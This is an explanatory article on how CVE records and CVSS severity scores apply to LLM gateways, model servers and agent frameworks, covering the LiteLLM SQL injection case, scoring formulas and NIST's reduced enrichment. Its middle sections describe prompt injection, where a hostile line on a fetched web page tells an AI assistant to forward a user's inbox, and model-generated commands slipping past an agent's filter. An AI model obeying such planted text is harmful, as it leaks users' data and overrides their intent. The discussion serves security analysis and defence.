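# How CVE severity ratings apply to LLM serving and agent software

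## What is a CVE, and what software runs a language model?

A CVE is a public identifier, such as CVE-2026-42208, with a short record of one known security flaw in a product. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international programme that has kept the catalogue of these flaws since 1999. Software makers, researchers and the people who install patches use the identifiers to tell whether they are talking about the same flaw. A record usually comes with a severity rating from 0 to 10, which the rating's author calculates using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and many organisations use that number to decide what to fix first. The catalogue includes flaws in the software that runs large language models and in the software that lets those models act through tools.

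The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read data they should not see, change data they should not change, or stop the system from working. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a product's security policy, even an unwritten one.

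The CVE programme authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers and publish records within an agreed scope. There are more than 530 CNAs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are software makers that cover their own products, but others are research groups, bug bounty firms and national response teams. The CNA whose scope best fits a flaw has the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides instead. For AI software, the CNA is often GitHub, which hosts the code of most open-source projects. It had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by about August.

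### One flaw, from report to record

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests between a company's applications and the models they use. In spring 2026 its makers received a report of a flaw through their bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. An application that calls LiteLLM sends a key, much like a password, and LiteLLM looks it up in its database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted whatever the caller sent as the key directly into the text of the database query. A caller with no valid key could therefore write part of the query and use it to read the database and perhaps alter it. This kind of flaw is called SQL injection, after the language used for database queries, and programmers have known about it for decades.

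Dholakia and Jaffer, who head the company behind LiteLLM, write in *Security Update* that they fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7 and released that version before publishing a GitHub advisory. A GitHub advisory is an entry in GitHub's own system for reporting software flaws, with its own identifier, a description, the affected versions and a severity. This one appeared on LiteLLM's page on 20 April. By 24 April, GitHub's staff had reviewed it and added it to the site's global database, which automatic tools use to warn developers who depend on the package. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public database of open-source flaws, credits the discovery to Tencent YunDing Security Lab.

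None of this required a CVE, and some advisories never get one. A project's maintainers can ask GitHub for an identifier, and GitHub usually reviews the request within 72 hours. GitHub reserved CVE-2026-42208 on 25 April, so the number existed but its public record was still empty. The record, the CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026), came out on 8 May. The programme's 72-hour deadline for publishing a record starts when a CNA makes the identifier public, not when it reserves it.

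In *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit the flaw came on 26 April, 36 hours after the advisory reached GitHub's global database and twelve days before the CVE record was published. The attacker went directly to the parts of the database that hold keys and passwords. Clark saw no sign that anyone then used a stolen key, so the break-in is unconfirmed. A security team that watched only for new CVE records would have learned of the flaw after this attempt.

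The published record labels the flaw CWE-89, which means SQL injection. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a numbered list of types of flaw. Each CVE identifies a particular flaw in a particular piece of software, and thousands of CVEs may share the same CWE. The CVE Program requires every record to give a type or cause, preferably as a CWE.

On the same day, the record appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The NVD includes every CVE and adds details to some of them, mainly severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST used to try to add these details to every CVE, but it stopped in April because submissions had grown too fast (NIST, 2026). In May, the NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* had no score from NIST and showed GitHub's score of 9.3.

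Also on 8 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. The KEV catalog is much shorter than the CVE catalog because CISA adds a flaw only when there is evidence that someone has exploited it. Each entry has a deadline that binds US federal civilian agencies. For LiteLLM, they had three days to apply the fix or stop using the product.

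### What the number means

CVSS turns a set of rated properties of a flaw, called metrics, into a score, and the score falls into one of four bands. A flaw is Critical if it scores 9.0 or more, High from 7.0 up to 8.9, and Medium from 4.0 up to 6.9. Any lower score above zero is Low.

GitHub uses the same bands in its advisories, though it often writes "Moderate" for Medium. Two versions of CVSS are in use. The LiteLLM advisory is rated Critical under both, with scores of 9.8 under version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0.

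CVSS measures a flaw's severity, which is how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do with it. It doesn't measure risk, which also depends on where the software runs, what it holds and whether anyone is attacking it. Dholakia and Jaffer similarly wrote that the practical impact of the flaw in their own software, LiteLLM, depended on network exposure, database permissions and the data stored. The flaw's published score is 9.3 both for a LiteLLM gateway on a student's laptop that holds one test key with two dollars of credit, and for one on the open internet that holds a bank's keys to every model provider it pays.

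### One request through the software

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant to read a supplier's web page and put the delivery date in the calendar. The request passes through several pieces of software, each of which acts on some input without checking it. Attackers look for unchecked inputs that they can control.

The request first reaches the gateway. LiteLLM checks the caller's key, applies spending and rate limits, and forwards the request to a model. Attackers can put anything in a request they send, including in the field for the key, and the SQL injection required nothing more. The gateway is a good target because it stores credentials for other services. Clark notes that a single row of LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's cloud.

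If the company runs its own model, the gateway passes the request to a model server, such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama. This program loads the model from a file, waits for requests on a network port and sends back the text the model generates. Its operator has to trust the model file, which may come from a stranger on a public download site. Some file formats can contain program code as well as numbers, and that code runs when the server opens the file. The network port is also a risk, because operators often run a model server without a login, assuming that only the gateway can reach it, and one wrong network setting can expose it to attackers.

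The most serious risk from an open port is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on a machine over a network. The attacker can then usually read, change or delete anything the program could. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) describes an example in Langflow, an open-source platform for building AI applications. Langflow ran code from an incoming request without requiring a login or using a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what code can reach).

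A large model does not fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so the model server splits the work among several worker processes, each with its own GPU and sometimes on separate machines. The workers constantly exchange messages and, for speed, tend to accept them without checking who sent them. This is reasonable on a closed network, but if an outsider can reach a worker's port, that worker will treat the outsider's messages as the server's own.

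The server also caches intermediate results, so when thousands of requests begin with the same long block of company instructions, it has to process that block only once. When several users share a cache, one of them may be able to tell from the speed of an answer that someone else recently sent the same opening text. A cache shared between machines also has a network port, and anyone who gains access to that port might read or alter the entries.

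An ordinary chatbot only displays the model's output as text. The assistant in this example also has agent software, which turns that output into actions. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) studied a popular open-source agent that takes orders through messaging apps and can run commands on its owner's computer. They observe that code determines what conventional software does, while the model's output controls what an agent does. Anyone who can influence what the model reads therefore has some influence over what the machine does.

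OpenClaw builds the model's input from standing instructions, the earlier conversation, add-on "skill" files that may come from a public registry, and any file or web page that a tool has fetched. It gives the skill files the same trust as the owner's instructions. The model receives all of this as text and cannot reliably tell its owner's orders from those a stranger has written into a web page. Text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions is called prompt injection. For example, if the supplier's page contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the reader's inbox, the model may try to do so.

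OpenClaw has checks around the model. It checks who sent a message, although Suwansathit and colleagues found that it relied on identity details that senders could change on the messaging platform. Before running a command, it compares the wording with a list of permitted commands and checks for the owner's approval. The command then runs either inside a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, or directly on the owner's machine with access to all the files.

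The last component is the calendar tool. Agent software commonly connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to models. The tool's server sends a list of what it can do, with descriptions. The model picks a tool, and the agent software calls it and returns the result to the model. The model reads both the descriptions and the results as text, so whoever runs the tool, or wrote a page it fetched, can attempt a prompt injection. The tool also has to verify who is calling it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* includes an entry on LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, which could continue with a blank identity after a key check failed, allowing a caller with an invented key to reach the tools.

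### Flaws with and without the model

Neither the blank-identity bug nor the SQL injection involves the language model. The SQL injection happens while LiteLLM is still checking the key. Both are ordinary software flaws, and the same mistakes would have the same effect in a gateway for weather data.

Other flaws are LLM-in-the-loop flaws, which an attacker can exploit only if a model takes part. For example, an agent's command filter might fail to recognise one way of writing a forbidden command. The defect is in the filter, and a programmer can repair it. But a stranger cannot type commands into the agent, so they put text on a web page and hope that the model reads it, obeys it and produces the command that gets past the filter. The official labels do not record the model's role. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, discuss an advisory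 for the language-processing package spacy-llm that is labelled CWE-94, for code injection. The label fits the defect in the code, but on their reading the attack reached it through prompt templates and model-generated text, and GitHub's advisory format has no field for that.

Finally, a model can behave badly even when no product has a flaw that qualifies for a CVE. For example, a user might talk it into giving forbidden advice, or it might make up a court case. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, excludes such jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and directs reports of them to other channels. Problems without a CVE record normally don't get a CVSS score either.

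There is no settled line between a vulnerability and mere bad behaviour by a model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* opposes assigning CVEs to models, and a working group that reported to the CVE Board likewise held that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. The group has been drafting guidance on when AI flaws should get a CVE. Under the CVE Program's current rules, a CNA may not grant or refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI. Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method should not count as a vulnerability under these rules, which seems to exclude most tricks for evading a chatbot's content filter. However, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning an identifier.

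This is hardest to apply to prompt injection. The hostile line on the supplier's page might make one assistant write a silly summary and make another email the inbox to a stranger. The model has failed in the same way both times, but only the second product has leaked anything, and its makers could have required the user's consent before any email went out. A CNA therefore has much better grounds for assigning a CVE to the flaw in the second product. Even then, the catalogue may not list the flaw if the assistant runs entirely on its maker's servers. The CVE rules allow records for hosted services, but OpenAI, for example, generally does not reserve identifiers for server-side issues.

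## How is a CVSS score calculated?

FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns CVSS and publishes the method for turning a flaw's metrics into a score. Version 3.1 dates from June 2019 and version 4.0 from November 2023. The two versions use similar metrics but calculate the score differently, which is why the LiteLLM flaw scores 9.8 under version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0.

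An analyst picks a value for each metric and records them in a string called a vector. In AV:N/AC:L, for example, the attack vector is Network and the attack complexity is Low. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, because very different flaws can share a score. Version 3.1 has 2,592 possible base vectors but only 101 possible scores. The vector also lets readers catch mistakes that they couldn't spot from the score alone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) has an example of a flaw that exposes an administrator's password and harms confidentiality only, but the vector printed beside it records harm to availability only.

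### The base metrics of version 3.1

The base score depends on eight metrics. The table gives the weight that FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* assigns to each metric value.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
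| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if scope changes: Low 0.68, High 0.50) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
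| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much harm the attack does to each | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

An **attack vector** of Network means that an attacker can reach the vulnerable component over a network, possibly from anywhere on the internet. Adjacent means that the attacker must be on the same local network, within Bluetooth range or inside a restricted domain such as a company VPN. Physical means that the attacker must touch the machine.

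The Local value of the Attack Vector metric is confusing because it covers both attackers who already have access to the machine and remote attackers who persuade someone to open a malicious file. The choice between Local and Network depends on how the data reaches the faulty code. If a browser saves a file and a separate program then opens it, FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to choose Local. If the program with the flaw receives the data over the network itself, they should choose Network. By this rule, a flaw exploited through a malicious model file can get either value, depending on whether a person downloads the file first or the model server fetches it.

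**Attack complexity** is High if the attacker has to do work specific to the target before they can expect to succeed, such as finding out a shared secret, getting between two machines on the network, or winning a race condition (making two operations happen in an unsafe order). Needing to know how the software works doesn't make the complexity High, because analysts assume that the attacker already knows. Needing an unusual configuration doesn't either. If the attack works only with a certain setting on, analysts rate the flaw as if it were on, provided the setting is reasonable. FIRST treats a setting as unreasonable if it disables security features or goes against the maker's documented advice.

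Privileges Required is Low if the attacker needs an ordinary user's access, and High if the attacker needs something like an administrator's control. User Interaction is Required if a human other than the attacker must take part, for instance by opening a file.

**Scope** changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different authority protects. For example, it changes if an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine and reads files on the host. SQL injection usually leaves scope unchanged because the application and its database normally share credentials and count as one unit.

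For **confidentiality, integrity and availability**, a High value means total loss, or a partial loss with direct and serious consequences, such as theft of the administrator's password. A Low value means that the attacker can read or change some data but has little control over which data, or that the service slows down without stopping. Availability refers to the service, not its data. An attacker who deletes every page of a website harms only integrity, because the web server is still running.

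Analysts count only what the attacker gains from the flaw, and only outcomes they are confident the attacker can reach. Suppose a web server reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request. The attacker might log in and take over the machine, but the analyst doesn't know whether there is anywhere to use the password. FIRST therefore records only a loss of confidentiality, for a score of 7.5. If the attacker already has an account on the machine and can log in again as administrator, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated High, and the score is 7.8.

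### Working out a 9.8

The formula first combines the three harms into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

It then scales this number, in one of two ways:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS, if scope is unchanged

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, if scope is changed

The other four metrics give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, capped at 10. If scope is changed, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 before applying the cap. If the impact subscore is zero or less, the base score is 0, however easy the attack is. The formula then rounds the result up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1.

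The worst flaw without a scope change lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a system, without logging in or needing another user to do anything. In its vector, the attack vector is Network, attack complexity is Low, privileges required and user interaction are both None, and all three harms are High.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impact sub-score | 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 | 0.915 |
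| Impact | 6.42 × 0.914816 | 5.873 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 3.887 |
| Sum | 5.873 + 3.887 | 9.760 |
| Base score | Round up to the next tenth | 9.8 |

The next table changes this vector a little at a time. All the other metrics keep the values they have in the 9.8.

| Change | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| User interaction required | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
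| High attack complexity | 2.22 | 5.87 | 8.1 |
| Harm to availability only | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Local vector and user interaction required | 1.83 | 5.87 | 7.8 |
| Changed scope | 3.89 | 6.05 | 10.0 |

All of these vectors appear in records for AI software. Requiring user interaction lowers the score by a full point and moves the flaw from Critical to High. An ordinary login requirement or an adjacent attack vector would have the same effect, because all three changes replace a weight of 0.85 with 0.62. High attack complexity lowers the score by 1.7 points. Flaws exploited through a malicious file are typically local and require user interaction.

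Full loss of availability alone scores 7.5, and so does full loss of confidentiality alone, so a flaw that lets a stranger crash a model server scores the same as one that lets a stranger read everything on it. Each further harm adds less to the score. Full loss of both confidentiality and integrity scores 9.1, and adding full loss of availability raises this by only 0.7.

With a changed scope, the sum is 10.73, which the formula caps at 10.0. No flaw can score above 9.8 without a scope change, so the difference between 9.8 and 10.0 depends on where the analyst thinks one system ends and another begins.

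### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, defines eleven base metrics. Attack vector and privileges required are nearly the same as in the previous version.

Attack complexity now covers only the defences an attacker must get past, such as randomisation of where a program keeps its data in memory, or an encryption key they have to obtain. A new metric, attack requirements (AT), covers other conditions the attack depends on that weren't put there for security, such as a race condition or the need to get between two machines on the network. Its value is None or Present.

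User interaction now has three values. Passive (P) means the victim does something ordinary, such as viewing a page the attacker has altered. Active (A) means the victim takes a specific, conscious step, such as importing a file or clicking through a warning. The third value, None, is unchanged.

FIRST also dropped scope in version 4.0. In version 3.1, an analyst who finds a scope change still records only one set of harms, for whichever component suffers more. Version 4.0 has two sets, with VC, VI and VA for harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system, and SC, SI and SA for the same harms to any subsequent system. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application's system.

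The calculation is new as well. Including the optional metrics described below, version 4.0 has about 15 million possible vectors, far too many for anyone to rank by hand. FIRST's CVSS group sorted them into 270 sets of roughly similar severity, which it calls MacroVectors. A vector's set depends on five things:

- how the attacker gets in, from attack vector, privileges and user interaction (three levels)
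- complexity and attack requirements (two levels)
- harm to the vulnerable system, weighted by how much its owner cares about each harm (five levels)
- harm to subsequent systems (three levels)
- evidence of exploitation (three levels)

Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 270 possible sets. A base score can use only 36 of them, because the others need information that only the software's user has.

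Members of the group then compared vectors from different sets and judged which was more severe. They ranked the sets with Elo, the chess rating system, treating each comparison as a game. Five of the group's more than 30 members marked where they thought each severity band, such as Low or Medium, should begin and end in the ranking, and the group averaged their answers. Within each band, a clustering algorithm assigned the available scores so that sets with similar Elo points got the same score. The result is a lookup table with one score for each set.

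That score applies to the most severe vectors in the set. For the others, the method interpolates by estimating how far they lie towards the next set down. For each of the five items in the list, it counts the steps between the vector and the top of its set, so that going from Network to Adjacent is one step and from Network to Local is two. It divides the steps by the depth of the set and multiplies the result by the difference between the set's score and that of the next set down. It then averages the results and subtracts the average from the set's score.

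A flaw scores 9.3 if an attacker can exploit it over the internet without logging in and it does full harm to the vulnerable system but none beyond it. Here is how changing some of these conditions affects the score in the two versions.

| Flaw with full harm to the vulnerable system | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Attacker must win a race condition | 8.1 | 9.2 |
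| Attacker must get past a memory defence | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Victim must view an altered page | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Full harm to other systems too | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The flaw scored 8.5 is in the same set as the 8.7 above it, but its attack vector is Local, two steps below Network, so interpolation lowers its score by 0.2.

The largest difference is for the race condition. Version 3.1 treats it as high complexity, which lowers the score by 1.7 points to 8.1. Version 4.0 records it under attack requirements, which lowers the score by 0.1 and leaves the flaw in the Critical band. An organisation that patches Critical flaws first would therefore deal with it at once under 4.0 but might leave it for weeks under 3.1. The 0.1 reduction is specific to this vector. Because the scores come from a table, the same condition can lower the score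 by more in other vectors.

FIRST explains that it split attack complexity into two metrics, attack complexity and attack requirements, because version 3.1 penalised getting past a memory defence and repeating an attack until it wins a race equally, though the first is much harder. Version 4.0 records the two obstacles separately in the vector, but either one still lowers the score of the flaw in the table by the same amount. The two metrics share two scoring levels, and either obstacle puts the flaw in the lower one. A flaw with both obstacles also gets 9.2, because there is no third level.

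Changing the harm to subsequent systems from None to Low also leaves a score of 9.3 unchanged, because both values belong to the bottom level and differences within that level don't affect the score. FIRST wanted every change in a metric to move the score by at least 0.1, but has since qualified this goal with "where possible" in its specification.

### Adjusting a score for time and place

A base score assumes a reasonable worst case. For a library, a package of code that other programs build on, the analyst must assume that a program feeds it unchecked data from the internet and runs it with high privileges. Both versions of CVSS let the software's users correct such assumptions with further metrics. FIRST leaves most of these corrections to users because a program's maker cannot know where each copy runs.

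In version 3.1, the temporal metrics adjust the base score for factors that change over time, multiplying it by up to three numbers. The multiplier for exploit code maturity ranges from 0.91, when no exploit code is available, to 1, when reliable code is widely available. An official fix multiplies the score by 0.95, and serious doubt about whether the flaw is real multiplies it by 0.92. A base score of 9.8 becomes 8.5 if there is an official fix and no exploit code. With all three multipliers at their lowest, it drops only to 7.8.

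Version 4.0 replaces these with one threat metric, exploit maturity, and gives it a stronger effect. Its values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported. If nobody sets the metric, it defaults to Attacked, so every 4.0 base score is calculated as if attackers were already using the flaw, and reports of real attacks can't raise it. The LiteLLM flaw's score, for example, stayed at 9.3 after Clark reported attempts to exploit it. The metric can only lower the scores of flaws with no reported attacks, and this requires someone to keep checking for reports.

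The environmental metrics describe a particular installation. Its owner can replace any base metric with a modified one that fits their own network. Take the 9.8 again, and suppose that the server is on a closed network which attackers can reach only from an adjacent machine. The modified attack vector is Adjacent, so its weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.835

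Score = 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8

Under version 4.0, the same change lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.7. FIRST allows the change only if the analyst is highly confident that the internet cannot reach the system. The effect varies between flaws. For a MySQL SQL injection flaw used as an example in FIRST's guides, closing off the network lowers the score from 6.4 to 5.4 in version 3.1 but only from 5.1 to 4.9 in version 4.0.

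Owners can also state how much they need confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, a Low requirement halves the weight of the corresponding impact, Medium leaves it unchanged and High multiplies it by 1.5, though the impact sub-score cannot exceed 0.915. If a vulnerability scored 9.8 affects a gateway on a student's laptop, where all three requirements are Low, the scaled impact falls to 4.02 and the score to 8.0. If attackers can reach the laptop only from an adjacent network, the score falls further to 6.9, a Medium severity. For a bank that sets all three requirements to High, the score remains 9.8 because the impact was already at its maximum. Version 4.0 assumes each requirement is High unless the owner chooses another value.

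These metrics can also raise a score. If a product normally requires an administrator's login but a company has turned the login off, it should set Modified Privileges Required to None. Version 4.0 also lets owners record that an attack could seriously injure people, which counts as the highest level of harm to subsequent systems.

Last come the supplemental metrics of version 4.0, which never affect the score:

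- Safety: whether people could suffer serious injury.
- Automatable: whether attackers can automate the whole attack across many targets.
- Recovery: whether the system recovers by itself, needs help or cannot recover.
- Value density: how much an attacker gains from one success. FIRST contrasts one person's email program with a central mail server.
- Response effort: how hard it is for users to respond to the flaw.
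- Provider urgency: the maker's own view, given as a colour.

The optional Value Density metric would distinguish a student's gateway from a bank's, but it doesn't change the score, so it won't affect how a program ranks flaws by that score.

FIRST asks people to label scores by the metrics used. CVSS-B means base metrics only, an added T means threat metrics are included, and an added E means environmental metrics are included. Scores in CVE records and the NVD are nearly always CVSS-B.

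### Arithmetic on labels

Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical are ordinal labels, meaning they have an order but no set distances between them. The version 3.1 formula assigns each label a numerical weight that the definitions don't support. Multiplying by these weights makes a network attack 4.25 times as exploitable as a physical one.

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made this objection in a 2018 white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*, arguing that the designers had turned ordered categories into numbers and done arithmetic on them without justifying it. In the journal article *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) repeated the argument. They also objected that too many organisations treat base scores as a measure of their own risk, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring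 needs to be replaced*. Aitel (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, recommended the white paper to fellow security specialists and described CVSS as a faulty way of reducing complicated judgements to a number.

The objection matters because the definitions alone don't settle which of two flaws scores higher, and the choice of weights can decide it. The malicious file in the table above scores 7.8 and the remote crash scores 7.5. If the weight for Local were 0.40 instead of 0.55, it would still lie between the weights for Physical and Adjacent, so the labels would keep their order. But the malicious file would then score 7.3, below the crash.

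In version 3.0, a flaw in the environmental formula could lower a score when the harm to confidentiality changed from Low to High. In one of FIRST's examples, the score fell from 5.6 to 5.5. The formula's fifteenth-power term caused the flaw, and FIRST adjusted the formula in version 3.1 to fix it.

FIRST defends the weights as a compact way of storing expert opinion, not as measurements. Its CVSS group began by sorting real flaws into severity levels by judgement, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until the scores matched those levels to within half a point. On this account, the fair test of the formula is whether it reproduces the experts' opinion.

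In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a study for NIST, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the CVSS 3.1 equation against expert judgment. They noted that FIRST had not published enough data for anyone to repeat the original fitting. They asked twelve experts to compare the severity of 66 vectors that cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. They then combined the answers and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS 3.1 that fully agreed with the combined answers. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

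This result answers part of the objection, because the formula gives roughly the order the experts wanted, whatever its arithmetic means. But all twelve experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, so the study cannot show whether they are right about which flaws do more damage.

The objection applies less to version 4.0, which no longer multiplies weights. Instead, experts compared flaws directly, which is a valid way to use ordinal labels, and FIRST has published how it turned those comparisons into scores. The order of the sets therefore has a justification that the old weights lacked.

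The distances between scores are still partly chosen for convenience. FIRST kept the old severity bands so that a High in version 4.0 would look like a High in version 3.1, then fitted the ranked sets into the numbers available in each band. Interpolation also treats all steps as the same size, so moving from Network to Adjacent counts as much as moving from Adjacent to Local. This again applies arithmetic to ordinal labels, although it usually changes a score by only a few tenths.

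In either version, a reader can reasonably take a 9.3 to be worse than a 6.9, but cannot reasonably treat an 8 as twice as bad as a 4 or compare the average score of a hundred servers with last year's average. Fixed cut-offs also need care. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, has required merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. In CVSS version 4.0, the boundary between 3.9 and 4.0 is based on where five volunteers, on average, thought Medium should begin.

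## Who assigns the score, and why do scores for one flaw differ?

FIRST lets anyone use CVSS, so anyone can score a flaw. Published scores for AI software mostly come from five kinds of organisation. The software's maker, called the supplier, normally scores a flaw in its own advisory. GitHub reviews many of those advisories and, as a CNA, puts a score in the CVE records it publishes. Third-party CNAs such as VulnCheck and VulDB, which run databases of flaws, write records for other people's products. NIST adds scores in the NVD. Distributors such as Red Hat, which packages open-source software for businesses, may score the flaw again for the versions they ship.

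The CNA that writes a CVE record fills in one part of it, and other organisations allowed by the CVE Program can add data in separate parts. One record can therefore hold several scores, and the score a company acts on depends on where its scanning tool gets its data.

### NIST stops scoring everything

Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to score every CVE itself, even if the CNA had already supplied a score. NIST had been falling behind since early 2024. It reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its analysts enriched (added details to) nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. That was 45% more than in any earlier year, but still short of the year's total, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts at 48,171.

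Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, which it aims to enrich within one business day
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as Executive Order 14028 defines it

All other CVEs still appear in the NVD, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. It also moved every unenriched CVE that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026 into this "Not Scheduled" category. NIST may enrich some of these later as resources allow, and anyone can email to request enrichment of a particular CVE.

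On the same day, NIST stopped routinely adding second scores, even for the priority groups. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an analyst now scores a flaw if nobody else has, and may add a second score if they notice that the existing one doesn't fit the CVSS guidelines or the public evidence. This would explain why the LiteLLM flaw still showed only GitHub's score in May, even though it was in the KEV catalog.

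It's hard to tell which AI software falls into the priority groups. The definition of critical software includes anything designed to run with elevated privileges, control access to data, or have direct access to networking or computing resources. A broad reading would cover almost every model server and any agent that can run commands. But Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists official categories that start with identity and credential systems, then operating systems, hypervisors and container environments. A gateway that checks keys and stores credentials might belong in the first category, but a model server or desktop agent doesn't clearly fit any of these.

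For AI software outside the three groups, the CNA's score will usually be the only one in the NVD, and NIST will not routinely check it. If the CNA gave no score, there may be none. The security company Sonatype examined 1,552 CVEs in open-source software, and its *Trust Issues* reports that 64% of open-source CVEs lacked a CVSS score in 2025. The loss of NIST's product lists may matter more than the loss of its scores. Many scanners compare those lists with the software a company has installed, so a flaw without a product list may never show up in a scan. GitHub's advisories partly fill this gap because they name the affected package versions.

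NIST has since started to look for a longer-term answer. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD for AI-powered vulnerability research. It accepted replies until 13 October. By then the NVD was also introducing a new kind of product data, which *Make Sense of It All* (BaseFortify, 2026) describes. *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, published a white paper in September on the quality of CVE records.

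### Two flaws in vLLM

CVE-2026-56340 affects the model server vLLM. A caller can send vLLM a prompt as text or as embeddings, which are the lists of numbers into which a model converts text. Some embeddings arrive in a compressed form that gives only the non-zero numbers and their positions. Versions 0.10.2 up to 0.13.0 did not check the positions, so a caller could send positions outside the list. This crashes the server and might also let the caller write to memory that the request should not affect. The attack works only if the operator has enabled embedding input.

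The second flaw, CVE-2026-9540, also lets a remote attacker disrupt vLLM, this time through its OpenAI-compatible API. VulDB describes the affected code only as "some unknown processing" in that component. The table shows how each organisation filled in the version 3.1 metrics.

| Metric | CVE-2026-56340, VulnCheck and Red Hat | CVE-2026-56340, NIST | CVE-2026-9540, VulDB and Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
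| Attack vector | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | Low | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None | None |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | None | None |
| Integrity | High | None | None |
| Availability | High | High | Low |
| Score | 8.8 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The CVE Program's record *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) contains matching vectors from VulnCheck and Red Hat, which scored the flaw as though the attacker would gain full control. NIST (2026) added its own vector six days after the record was published, although the flaw already had a score and the new policy was in force. NIST counted the crash but not the possible memory corruption, which the description mentions only as a "potential" result. This fits FIRST's rule that analysts should record only outcomes they are confident an attacker can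 achieve.

NIST and VulnCheck also disagree about whether the attacker needs an account, and NIST's answer is the more severe. This partly offsets their difference on harm, so the 1.3-point gap between their scores understates their disagreement. Combining NIST's answer on privileges with VulnCheck's on harm would give a score of 9.8, while the opposite combination would give 6.5. The flaw could therefore be rated Medium, High or Critical, depending on which organisation's published answer is used for each of the eight questions.

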